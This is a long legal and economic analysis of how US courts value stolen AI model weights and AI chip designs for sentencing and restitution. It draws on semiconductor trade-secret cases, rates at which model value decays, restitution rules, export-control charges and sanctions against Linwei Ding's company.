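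If the thief took individual blocks, the court could value each one at what it cost. That may understate the thief's gain. A competitor that has designed everything except a fast link between chips might be delayed for a year without it, and SemiAnalysis estimates that a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars. The link's cost would then be a small fraction of what the thief gained by stealing it. Cost would overstate the gain if the thief grabbed files at random and ended up with half a dozen blocks that don't work together.

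Both sides should also consider what the thief already had. An experienced chip designer may need only the piece it was missing, whereas a startup with no chip engineers can do little even with a complete set of code. This difference is relevant to the costs the thief avoided and to evidence of intent, but not to what the owner spent developing the files.

### How courts have valued semiconductor secrets

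No publicly known judgment puts a dollar value on a stolen accelerator design. Chip companies sue over design files, but these cases can end without a public figure. Apple accused the startup Rivos in 2022 of hiring engineers who took confidential files on its processors, and the two settled in 2024 without announcing an amount. The best-known figures come from cases about manufacturing.

The biggest of these cases involved secrets stolen from Micron, the largest US maker of memory chips. In 2018 prosecutors charged the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC and the Chinese state-owned company Fujian Jinhua with stealing Micron's secrets for making DRAM, the working memory in most computers. The Justice Department valued the secrets at up to $8.75 billion and said each company could face a fine of more than $20 billion.

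UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, less than 1 percent of the government's valuation. If the parties relied on the rule that caps fines at three times the stolen secret's value, they must have accepted a value of at least $20 million. The parties negotiated the fine, as they did Levandowski's $1.5 million figure in his case, and UMC also agreed to cooperate against Fujian Jinhua.

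Despite that cooperation, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Fujian Jinhua in February 2024 after a trial without a jury, according to Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). She concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove the company misappropriated Micron's data, as The Star's *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case* (2024) reported. So no judge had to decide whether the secrets were worth $8.75 billion. Micron settled its civil disputes with both companies on confidential terms.

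*ASML v. XTAL* produced a very large civil award. ASML makes the machines that print patterns on chips, and its subsidiary Brion writes software that corrects the patterns on masks so that they print accurately. According to ASML's complaint, XTAL recruited Brion employees and had them copy trade secrets onto hard drives while they still worked at Brion. XTAL brought a competing product to market very quickly and took one of ASML's customers.

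In November 2018 a California jury awarded ASML $223 million in its trade secret case against XTAL, as Winston & Strawn's *California Jury Awards More Than $220 Million in Trade Secret Theft Case* reports. The jury also found that XTAL had acted maliciously, which allowed punitive damages, and the final judgment was $845 million. Most of the judgment was based on the research costs XTAL had saved. ASML had claimed little for its own out-of-pocket losses (ASML, 2019).

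XTAL was bankrupt by then, so ASML expected to collect none of the money and took most of XTAL's intellectual property instead. The settlement also ended the appeals, so no higher court reviewed the figure. The verdict is good evidence that a jury will accept avoided cost as a measure of damages for chip technology, but weaker evidence of what the technology was worth, because a bankrupt defendant has little reason to keep contesting the amount.

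The most recent case involved TSMC's 2-nanometer process. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. He got former colleagues to give him process secrets so that Tokyo Electron could win more equipment orders from TSMC. In April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced him to ten years in prison, partly under the National Security Act, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Three other TSMC engineers received two to six years.

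The sums were small by comparison. The court imposed a suspended fine of NT$150 million, about $4.8 million, on the Tokyo Electron subsidiary (Taipei Times, 2026). It also ordered the company to pay TSMC NT$100 million, about $3.2 million, according to *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron engineer to 10 years*. The defendants could appeal.

Taiwan has no equivalent of the US loss table, and its national security law protects designated technologies for their importance to the country. Chen's sentence therefore can't be converted into a dollar value. A US court would have struggled to estimate the loss, because Tokyo Electron was trying to sell machines to the company it had taken the information from. TSMC might have bought equipment it would otherwise have rejected, but it wasn't going to lose chip customers to Tokyo Electron.

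| Case | What the secrets concerned | Largest public figure | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | developing and making memory chips | $8.75 billion, from prosecutors | $60 million fine for UMC, acquittal for Fujian Jinhua |
| *ASML v. XTAL* | software used in manufacturing | $845 million judgment | uncollectable |
| TSMC | manufacturing process | $4.8 million fine | suspended |
| Google (Ding) | accelerator architecture and data-center systems | under $190,000 in restitution | on appeal |

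The Google case is the only one in the table that is mainly about design, and it has by far the smallest figure. Cases about manufacturing secrets are a poor guide to a design's value because one process can be used to make hundreds of different chips for many customers. A figure for a stolen process could therefore be far too high for the stolen design of one chip, even if both thefts involved the same factory.

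### Chips compared with weights

The need for a factory generally favors the defense. When someone posts model weights online, any company with enough servers gets a working model. Most people who download an accelerator layout can't use it, because only a few factories could make the chip, and those factories depend on the trust of companies like the victim. Posting either one destroys its secrecy, but the chip company may keep nearly all its sales.

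If a thief manufactures chips from the stolen design, the harm is easier to measure, because factories keep records of wafers and buyers can show the chips they bought. Nvidia kept 71 percent of its revenue as gross profit in the year to January 2026, so 1,000 lost sales at $30,000 each would cost it about $21 million, enough to add 20 offense levels under the federal sentencing guidelines. Anthropic, at its 2025 margin, would lose $12 million on the same revenue. Nvidia would lose much less if another customer was waiting for those chips, as would an AI developer short of computing capacity if another customer was waiting for that capacity.

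Some accelerators are not sold, so their owners would lose no sales if the designs were stolen. OpenAI has relied almost entirely on Nvidia's chips and wants its own designs to power 10 gigawatts of computing by 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). The design is valuable to OpenAI because it makes computing cheaper, and it would still do so if a thief had a copy. OpenAI would lose money only if a competitor used the chip to offer lower prices.

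A stolen design can stay useful for longer than stolen weights, which gives the thief more time to overcome these obstacles. Nvidia expects to use Groq's technology for five years, and companies reuse blocks from one generation of chips in the next. A competitor could still be using the code for a stolen chip's memory controller after the chip is obsolete.

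## How quickly the value falls, and the date that counts

Linwei Ding finished copying Google's files in April 2023, and the judge sentenced him in September 2026. If he had taken model weights instead of chip documents, they would have been several generations out of date by then. A court that valued such weights as of the theft could reach a figure thousands of times higher than a court that valued them as of the sentencing.

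### The price of equal capability

The steepest broad estimate of how fast AI loses value comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill, and found that the cost had fallen about 13-fold a year. If stolen weights lost value at the same rate, their value would follow this formula:

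V(t) = V(0) × 13^(−t)

V(0) is the value at the theft, and t is the number of years since. The half-life is ln 2 ÷ ln 13, or about 0.27 years (3.2 months). For weights worth $400 million when stolen, the formula gives these figures.

| Time since the theft | Value | Levels added |
|---|---|---|
| none | $400 million | 28 |
| 3 months | $211 million | 26 |
| 6 months | $111 million | 24 |
| 1 year | $31 million | 20 |
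| 2 years | $2.4 million | 16 |
| 3 years | $180,000 | 8 |

On Ding's dates, about 40 months would separate the last upload from the sentence, and the value would be down to roughly $75,000.

The 13-fold annual fall is an average. Roodman and Bye found falls of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for math. The fall also slows over time. The cost of a given score drops by 66 percent a quarter when a model has just reached it, but by only 32 percent a quarter two years later. A constant rate therefore understates the early fall and overstates the later one.

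A single pair of models can show a much faster fall. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than eleven weeks earlier, on September 3, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Most of the saving came from Sol's list prices, which are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's. If the cost kept falling at that pace, it would drop about 10,000-fold in a year, so an expert shouldn't derive a rate from one pair of models.

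### What happens to the weights themselves

The 13-fold rate describes what a buyer pays for equal capability from any source. The price of a particular model falls much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that each model's own price fell by only about 7 percent a year, while prices at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a margin of error from about 10 to 59 percent. Developers mostly keep old prices unchanged and release better models at similar prices.

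Zhu's 40 percent decline is still far slower than the 13-fold decline, partly because it covers the whole market, while Roodman and Bye followed only the cheapest model that reached each score. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which Zhu cites, reports that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. The choice of measure greatly affects a $100 million valuation.

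| What the measure follows | Fall per year | Half-life | $100 million after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| one model's own list price (Zhu) | 7 percent | 10 years | $93 million |
| list prices at constant capability (Zhu) | 40 percent | 16 months | $60 million |
| price of a given benchmark performance (*The Price of Progress*) | 5- to 10-fold | 4 to 5 months | $10 million to $20 million |
| cheapest way to reach a given score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 3.2 months | $8 million |

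The value of the weights depends on the profit someone can make from them, which none of these figures measures. The 7 percent rate is too slow because customers leave for better models even if the old model's price never changes. The 13-fold rate is probably too fast for most models, because customers don't all leave at once. They have tested their software with one model and may not trust a cheaper one just because it gets the same score on a science exam. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, which is closer to what customers buy.

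But profit can disappear faster than the formula suggests. If serving customers costs 60 cents per dollar of sales, a 40 percent price cut removes all the profit. A seller who had to match a 13-fold annual fall in prices would lose all its profit in about two and a half months, unless serving costs fell too.

Most public evidence on how long people keep using a model concerns scientists. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Scientific use of models released in 2019 peaked about four years after release, while use of 2023 models peaked after a year and a half. With each later release year, a model's use stayed above half its peak for 23 percent less time. Papers take months to write and publish, so business use probably peaks sooner.

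Retirement dates are easier to find but vary widely. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. Anthropic sold access to Claude 3 Opus for about 22 months. A developer may retire a model because it is expensive to serve or because its successor needs the chips, so the date doesn't prove that the weights are worthless. The release of a newer version doesn't prove it either. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page already labels that model deprecated, though OpenAI was still selling it in November.

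Retiring a model can even make a copy of it harder to replace. Researchers who built a study on a commercial model can't rerun it once the developer withdraws the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) discusses this problem, but these researchers are a small market.

Old weights can also be the starting point for a new model, as V3 was for DeepSeek's R1. A thief could train them further with methods published after the theft, or use their outputs to train a smaller model. *Wasted large language models* (2026) argues that developers should reuse old models more often, but concedes that this is unlikely to become common while capabilities are rising so quickly. A court should probably count this remaining value only if the thief planned to build on the weights and couldn't have started equally well from a free model.

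### When a free model catches up

Stolen weights lose most of their market value once an equally good model is free, because an open-weight model limits what anyone will pay for a closed one. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. It had earlier found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

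For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date when the best closed model wasn't significantly better. An open-weight model that was probably still slightly worse could therefore count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI said even that may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

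Other estimates are mostly longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, and the British government's AI institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An expert could defend any lag from four to ten months for a leading model. The figure should come from tests that resemble the work buyers want done.

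Using the lag as a cutoff date can produce a total similar to that from a gradual decline at the 13-fold rate. Suppose a company makes $5 million in its first month of selling access to stolen weights.

| Assumption | Total profit | Levels added |
|---|---|---|
| steady profit for ten months | $50 million | 22 |
| steady profit for four months | $20 million | 20 |
| profit falling 13-fold a year, with no end date | $23 million | 20 |

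The last row is the first month's profit multiplied by 12 ÷ ln 13, or about 4.7. An expert who applies the decay rate and also stops counting profit at four months adjusts for the same competition twice.

### Chip designs

Chip designs lose value more slowly. Nvidia launched its H100 in 2022 and the first Blackwell chips in 2024, and has since moved to a yearly schedule. Google announced its fourth-generation TPU in 2021, its sixth in 2024 and its seventh in 2025. A chip usually sells in large numbers for two or three years, and buyers keep it running for longer. The big cloud companies mostly write off their servers over five or six years.

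Buyers move to new generations quickly when they can get them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about 20 percent more powerful after three months. This increase reflects a change in which chips Broadcom shipped, so it doesn't mean the older ones lost 20 percent of their value.

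Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing, which implies that the price of computing halves about every 19 months. At that rate, a chip design worth $400 million in April 2023 would still have been worth about $96 million when the judge sentenced Ding. The price of computing is only a rough proxy for the value of a design, but the gap between $96 million and the $75,000 for weights is so large that it would remain even if the estimate were well off.

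The value of a chip design can also rise after a theft. Ding's files covered the sixth-generation TPU, which Google didn't announce until about a year after he finished copying. An unreleased design becomes worth more as engineers fix its faults and prepare it for manufacture. But a thief who needs two years to get chips made starts selling them after the design's value has peaked. A court estimating the thief's profits should use the prices expected when the thief could first have delivered chips.

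### The date at sentencing

The sentencing guideline doesn't set a general date for valuing stolen property. Courts usually use its value at the time of the theft, but the relevant date depends on how they measure the loss.

Intended loss depends on what the thief was trying to do at the time of the theft. If the thief planned to take $10 million of the developer's profit over the following year, the intended loss is $10 million, even if a free model would have ruined the plan within two months.

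To measure actual loss, a court can count the developer's lost sales month by month. It doesn't need a decay formula, because the sales records already reflect the model's age. The formula is useful only when a court knows the model's value on one date and needs its value on another.

The fall in value is harder to measure, because the court has to value the secret as of the theft but usually knows what happened later. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sinclair Refining v. Jenkins Petroleum* (1933), where a company had broken a promise to hand over a patent. Justice Cardozo wrote that later experience was "a book of wisdom that courts may not neglect". Under that approach, a judge could use the actual release date of a competing open-weight model instead of a forecast made at the time of the theft. This might help either side, since the model could have come out earlier or later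 than expected.

The amount the owner originally spent on development doesn't change with time, but the cost of recreating the model falls. The date therefore matters only if the court measures development cost by what it would cost to recreate the model.

Courts have little reason to value stolen files as of sentencing, though defendants would prefer that date. Two people who stole the same file on the same day could get very different offense levels because one had a slower trial. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and he wasn't convicted until January 2026. At the 13-fold rate, weights would have lost about 99 percent of their value between those dates.

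### The date for restitution

The restitution statute, 18 U.S.C. §3663A, does set the valuation dates. If the thief can't return the property, or returning it isn't enough, the thief must pay the greater of the property's value on the date of the damage, loss or destruction and its value on the date of sentencing. The court then subtracts the value of anything returned, measured on the date it was returned.

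This rule protects victims whose property loses value while they wait. Suppose a thief takes a developer's only copy of weights worth $400 million and returns it a year later, when it is worth $31 million. The thief owes the difference of $369 million. The Supreme Court reached a comparable result in *Robers v. United States* (2014), where a man obtained mortgages by fraud and the lenders later sold the houses in a falling market. He had to cover the part of the loss caused by falling prices, which the Court considered foreseeable. It is at least as easy to foresee that an AI model will become obsolete.

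But the rule covers only property that the victim lost or that the offense damaged, so it seldom helps the owner of a copied file. In Ding's case, the files' value in 2022 and 2023 would have counted under the statute, rather than their value in 2026, but only if Google had lost the files.

### The head start

Civil courts often limit an owner's damages to the period of the thief's head start, which is the time the thief gained over a competitor who developed the same thing honestly. Under the official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state trade secret laws, an owner can recover damages for the period when the information is still secret, plus any further time the thief keeps an advantage over honest competitors.

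The idea developed largely in cases about injunctions. In *Winston Research v. 3M* (1965), former 3M employees had used its secrets to build a competing tape recorder. The Ninth Circuit upheld an order barring them from using the secrets for two years, the time an honest competitor would have needed to catch up. In *Lamb-Weston v. McCain Foods* (1991), about a blade for cutting curly fries, the same court upheld an eight-month order. The Federal Circuit applied the same limit to monetary awards in *ams-OSRAM v. Renesas*.

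The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones suggests that stolen weights give a head start of four to ten months. It could be shorter for a lab that was about to finish an equally good model of its own. A court is unlikely to let a thief end the head start early by publishing the weights.

A court might also have to decide how to treat profit that the thief earns after the head start from contracts won during it. If customers signed for three years because the stolen model was the best available, some of the later profit comes from the theft. This argument is weaker for weights than for chips, because many AI customers can leave at any time, while a company that designs its servers around a chip may buy it for years.

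Ding never built anything with Google's files, so he gained no head start. If he had used the TPU documents to develop a chip, his head start would have been the development time they saved him. The long wait between the theft and his sentence would not have affected it.

### Why fast decay can mean a high value

A prosecutor can argue that a rapid fall in value makes the theft of a new model more serious, because a thief who takes it on release day gets the months when it is worth most. At the 13-fold rate, a model earns 47 percent of its lifetime profit in its first three months. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium when they first reach a new level of performance, which would explain why prices fall fastest at the start.

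Customers will also pay more for the newest model even while older capabilities get cheaper. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at two and a half times the current price of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A lead can have lasting effects too, because a lab that uses a stolen model to speed up its own research keeps the results after the model is obsolete.

This is a good reason to value weights as of the date of the theft, but not to add a premium for the lead, because the price a buyer would have paid on that date already includes the months of advantage. The decay rate also can't establish how high that price was, since a cheap model can become obsolete as quickly as an expensive one. At sentencing, the court has to determine the developer's loss, which may be small because the developer still leads every competitor except the thief.

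The argument is strongest when the thief takes an unreleased or very new model and can start using it immediately. It is much weaker for a model that has been on sale for ten months, because at the 13-fold rate the model retains only about 12 percent of its original value.

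## Harms to safety and national security that have no price

Officials and AI developers often describe the theft of frontier weights as dangerous, not just expensive. The danger is mostly to people other than the model's owner, and hardly any of it appears in anyone's financial accounts.

### What thieves could do with a stolen model or chip

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, made an early case for guarding weights. Weights are the product of the computing, data and research behind a model, and anyone who has them can use the model without the developer's supervision. The report lists 38 ways an attacker might obtain them.

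Misuse is the most direct danger. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and a thief can run the weights without them. The developer trains other safeguards into the model, but a skilled team can usually train them out. Anthropic tightened the security around its weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

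Another fear is that a foreign military or intelligence service will use the stolen model. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) reports that US officials have long warned that Beijing and others want American technology and may use AI against American interests. In a February 2026 post on distillation, Anthropic warned that foreign labs could pass copied abilities, without the safeguards, to military and surveillance systems. Stolen weights would give those labs the original model instead of an imitation.

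Theft of model weights could also shorten a country's lead in AI, because a rival would get in a day what it might have needed months to match. A stolen chip design would take longer to help a rival, but it could weaken export controls if the thief's country had a factory able to make the chip.

The size of these dangers depends on what people can already download. Anyone can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by roughly four to ten months. A theft therefore adds only the danger from what the stolen model can do that open ones can't, and only until they catch up. That may be very little for most tasks, but a few months could matter a great deal if the stolen model has just become good enough to help with a weapon.

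### Why the loss figure leaves them out

The sentencing guideline counts only pecuniary harm, so it leaves out a higher risk of an attack or a shorter national lead. In *Xue*, Judge Chagares wouldn't count even the owner's loss of exclusive control without proof of financial harm. Lifhits (2024), in *Sentencing Economic Espionage in an Era of Great Power Competition*, calls the result a "national security disconnect" and treats the guidelines' reliance on loss as a flaw.

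It matters less that the harm would fall on people other than the owner. Actual loss can include money that anyone foreseeably lost. If a criminal gang used stolen weights to break into hospitals, the hospitals' costs could count against the thief who sold the weights to the gang. But the attack would have to happen before the sentencing, and investigators would have to trace it to the stolen copy. Intended loss doesn't require an attack. A thief who takes weights to steal $50 million from banks intends a $50 million loss, even if the plan is hopeless.

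For government secrets, the sentencing guidelines use classification as a proxy for importance, so courts don't have to estimate a price. An older edition of the manual, reproduced by Justia, sets the offense level for gathering national defense information at 35 if the material was top secret and 30 otherwise. For someone with no criminal record, the corresponding ranges are 168 to 210 months and 97 to 121 months in prison. The same approach wouldn't work for most model weights, because the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls.

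Guideline §2B1.1 does contain some increases that don't depend on price. Knowingly benefiting a foreign government adds 4 levels and brings the total to at least 14. An engineer who gives frontier weights to a foreign government, and is caught before anyone loses money, therefore starts at the same level as someone who stole just over $150,000 with no other increases. Abusing a position of trust raises the engineer's level to 16, for a sentencing range of 21 to 27 months.

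Another provision adds 2 levels, also with a minimum offense level of 14, if the offense involved a conscious or reckless risk of death or serious injury. It could apply to someone who sold unguarded weights to a group that wanted a weapon, though no court appears to have used it that way.

### The departure that disappeared

Until November 2025, the manual had two provisions that fit this problem well. The commentary to §2B1.1 allowed a judge to sentence above the range if the offense caused or risked substantial non-monetary harm. A separate policy statement, §5K2.14, allowed the same if a crime significantly endangered national security, public health or safety.

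The U.S. Sentencing Commission deleted both provisions when it eliminated departures, and it now reprints the old provisions in an appendix. Judges had increasingly relied on the general sentencing statute instead of departures, according to the Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025). The Commission had no particular objection to these two provisions.

Under 18 U.S.C. §3553(a), a judge can still consider danger when choosing a sentence. The factors include the nature and seriousness of the offense, the need to deter others and the need to protect the public, and none of these requires a dollar figure. The judge can go as high as the statutory maximum but has to explain why, and a sentence far from the guidelines range needs a stronger explanation than one close to it.

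Defendants lost a little protection in the change. A judge who planned to depart on a ground nobody had raised had to give notice first. The Supreme Court held in *Irizarry v. United States* (2008) that this rule doesn't cover variances under the general statute. A defendant might therefore first learn at the hearing that the judge is considering national security, although a fair judge would allow time to respond.

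Judges more often use this discretion to shorten sentences for economic crimes. In 2024, judges varied below the guideline range without a government request in 27.5 percent of sentences under §2B1.1, according to Ifrah Law's *White-Collar Sentencing Under the Amended Guidelines*.

In December 2025 the Sentencing Commission proposed a sentencing increase for non-economic harm, but published accounts disagree about whether it was adopted. A client alert from the law firm Benesch, *New Sentencing Guidelines for Economic Crimes Effective November 1, 2026* (2026), reported that the Commission had adopted the whole package unchanged, including that increase and a loss table with half as many rows. *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the Commission had adopted neither the increase nor the new table.

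The official text from the U.S. Sentencing Commission supports Bishop's account. It raises the dollar amounts in §2B1.1, keeps all sixteen rows of the loss table and adds nothing about non-economic harm. Resch (2026), in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, lists the subjects of the seven amendments, and non-economic harm isn't among them. Benesch seems to have described the proposal instead of the adopted text. Even the proposal was about harm to victims, such as emotional trauma and invasion of privacy, so prosecutors would have struggled to apply it to a danger to the whole country.

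### Two sentences where security was at stake

Peter Williams, a manager at a US defense contractor, stole eight components of hacking software over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. His employer sold such tools only to the US government and selected allies. In February 2026 Judge AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. She said stealing from such a company "necessarily implicates national security" and noted that Williams acknowledged harming the intelligence agencies of two countries.

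The financial loss could explain the sentence just as well. Williams admitted that he had cost his employer $35 million, which added 22 levels under the table then in force. Adding those to a base of 6, plus 2 for sending secrets abroad and 2 for abusing trust, minus 3 for the guilty plea, gives a total of 29. The range at that level is 87 to 108 months. The judge may have reached her range differently, but his 87-month sentence is at the bottom of this one. The security harm doesn't seem to have lengthened the sentence, though it may have kept her from going lower.

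The case of Chenguang Gong is closer to the theft of an AI chip design. In 2023 Gong copied more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company that had hired him to manage chip design. The files included blueprints for chips in infrared sensors that detect missile launches and warn aircraft of heat-seeking missiles. The Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* said some of the secrets were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Prosecutors argued that the theft was the culmination of a long pattern of stealing technology to benefit China's military.

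Yet Gong's plea agreement put the intended loss at more than $3.5 million, the threshold for an 18-level increase in the loss table. With the same adjustments for trust and the guilty plea, the total offense level is 23 and the range is 46 to 57 months. He was sentenced to 46 months, fined $100,000 and ordered to pay $77,408 in restitution.

In both cases, prosecutors talked about national security, and the sentence matches the bottom of a range that depends heavily on a dollar figure. This suggests that even judges who take the danger seriously may start from that figure, though two cases can't establish a pattern.

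Linwei Ding received a much shorter sentence, and his judge overturned the espionage verdict because there was too little evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported. The Justice Department is appealing that acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). If an appeals court restores the verdict, Ding could be resentenced, with the 4-level increase available again.

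### Export-control charges

Prosecutors who can't prove a loss have good reason to look for an export violation, which lets them avoid the valuation problem. Willfully exporting controlled technology without a license carries up to 20 years in prison per violation, whatever the technology is worth. The sentencing guideline for export offenses, §2M5.1, starts at level 26 if the defendant evaded national security controls. A theft that starts at level 6 reaches level 26 only if the loss exceeds $15 million.

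Export-control charges work better for chip designs than for weights. The Commerce Department controls technology for developing and producing advanced AI chips. In January 2025 it added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but in May it said it would rescind that rule and wouldn't enforce it. Other rules restrict exports for weapons programs and some military uses. A charge over weights would therefore depend on the recipient and on the rules in force on the day of the transfer.

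The government must also prove that the defendant sent the file abroad or gave it to a foreign national, and knew this was illegal. Many of Gong's files carried the label "EXPORT CONTROLLED", which is good evidence that he knew the law restricted their export. But an engineer who copies files to a drive at home hasn't exported them, and Gong pleaded guilty only to theft.

### Sanctions on Ding's company and its investors

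On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company Zhisuan and four entities connected to its investor, the Beijing startup program MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which covers foreign companies that knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. A department spokesman said "theft of trade secrets is a serious threat" to all three, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

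Ding had told MiraclePlus about his experience with Google's internal systems, and it gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The Act covers only thefts on or after January 5, 2023, the day it became law. Ding copied files from May 2022 to April 2023, so only the last few months of copying qualify.

The Act requires at least five penalties from a list. OFAC, the Treasury office that administers US sanctions, imposed exactly five on MiraclePlus's funds, according to its *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). It blocked the funds' property in the United States and restricted loans, foreign exchange, bank transfers and investment by Americans. Blocking already prohibits nearly all dealings except importing goods, so the other four penalties add little.

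The government had used the Act only once before. It sanctioned the Russian broker Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliate on the day of Williams's sentencing, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

The sanctions required no dollar figure, jury or proof beyond reasonable doubt. The State Department called the theft significant seven weeks after a judge ordered less than $190,000 in restitution for it. Both can be right because they were answering different questions, but the designation isn't independent evidence of how much harm Ding did. ABC News reported that China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's AI progress has nothing to do with stolen secrets.

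Sanctions can reach investors whom a US court could never sentence. They have little effect on a company with no American money, customers or suppliers. Google also gets none of the property they block.

### Putting a figure on the danger

In 1986 the Sentencing Commission worked on a system for every federal crime that would add up all the harms an offender had caused. One proposal involved quadratic roots. The Commission gave up, mostly for practical reasons, according to the old introduction to its manual, reprinted in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 836*.

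An expert who put a dollar figure on these harms from stolen weights would face different tests at sentencing and in a civil trial. The ordinary rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing, but the information must be reliable enough to be probably accurate. In a civil trial, the judge must find it more likely than not that the expert applied a reliable method to sufficient facts. An owner who sues can't collect for harm to the public, so the figure would matter mainly in criminal cases.

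The most obvious method multiplies a probability by a cost:

expected harm = (chance of an attack with the theft − chance without it) × damage from the attack

Federal agencies already put a dollar value on preventing a death when they assess regulations. The Department of Transportation has used roughly $13 million, which would put the deaths in an attack that killed 1,000 people at about $13 billion. It is harder to estimate how much the theft increased the chance of that attack, and the value a court assigns to the harm would depend almost entirely on that estimate.

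| Added chance of the attack | Expected harm | Levels, if it counted as loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.3 million | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13 million | 18 |
| 1 in 100 | $130 million | 24 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.3 billion | 30 |

Two honest experts' estimates of the harm could easily differ by a factor of 100. To be reliable enough, an estimate would need data on similar events, tests of how much the stolen model adds to what free models can already do, and evidence about who received the file. Forecasters with good records might narrow the disagreement, but there are hardly any past cases to check their forecasts against.

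Even a perfect estimate wouldn't count as a loss under the guideline, because actual loss is harm that resulted from the offense, and this attack hasn't happened. A judge could use the estimate only as background for a decision under the general statute.

Protective spending is more promising as a measure of loss because it is money someone has actually paid. A government agency might spend $12 million replacing tools or repairing software because a thief sold a capable hacking model to a hostile buyer. If the thief should have expected that, the $12 million arguably counts as actual loss, which would add 18 levels. The agency would need invoices, a record of what it had planned to spend anyway, and evidence that the theft caused the extra spending. The usual evidence falls short of this. In the Williams case, the Justice Department gave a figure for the contractor's loss but only described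 the impact on the contractor's government customers.

A defendant could reply that victims shouldn't be able to create a loss by spending money to guard against a harm that may never happen. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), where people had paid to avoid surveillance they merely feared. That case was about who may sue, so it doesn't control sentencing. The argument would be stronger if nobody knew whether the thief had passed on the file than if a buyer was already using it.

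The developer's existing security budget is poor evidence of harm. The company would have spent that money without this theft, and its budget mostly reflects the risks it faces itself, which may be much smaller than those the public faces.

The cost of regaining a national lead is the weakest of the three. An expert might say that a country that spends $10 billion a year on AI research and loses six months of its lead has lost $5 billion. But the country still has the research, and its developers can still build on it. Extra spending also doesn't recover lost time proportionally. Governments increase AI budgets for many reasons, and a decision by Congress to spend more is a political choice that comes between the theft and the added spending.

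Such a claim would need at least a budget request tied to the theft and an official who could answer questions about it. Some of the evidence would probably be classified. If a judge relies on confidential information in sentencing, federal rules require the judge to give the defense at least a summary and a chance to comment. The defense may not be able to test an estimate in the billions with only a summary.

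### Whether the danger should lengthen the sentence

The case for considering danger to the public in sentencing is strongest when the developer loses no money. Giving model weights to a foreign intelligence service may not reduce the developer's sales, so under the loss table the crime would count as less serious than stealing a used car. Ignoring the danger is hard to defend if sentences are meant partly to protect the public.

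There are also strong reasons not to put a dollar figure on these harms. The figure would be a guess, but it would count as much at sentencing as a loss proven by bank records, and it could add 30 levels under the federal sentencing guidelines. It could also punish someone for a chain of events they never considered. An engineer who copies weights to impress a new employer may not imagine that a foreign intelligence service will later steal them from a home computer.

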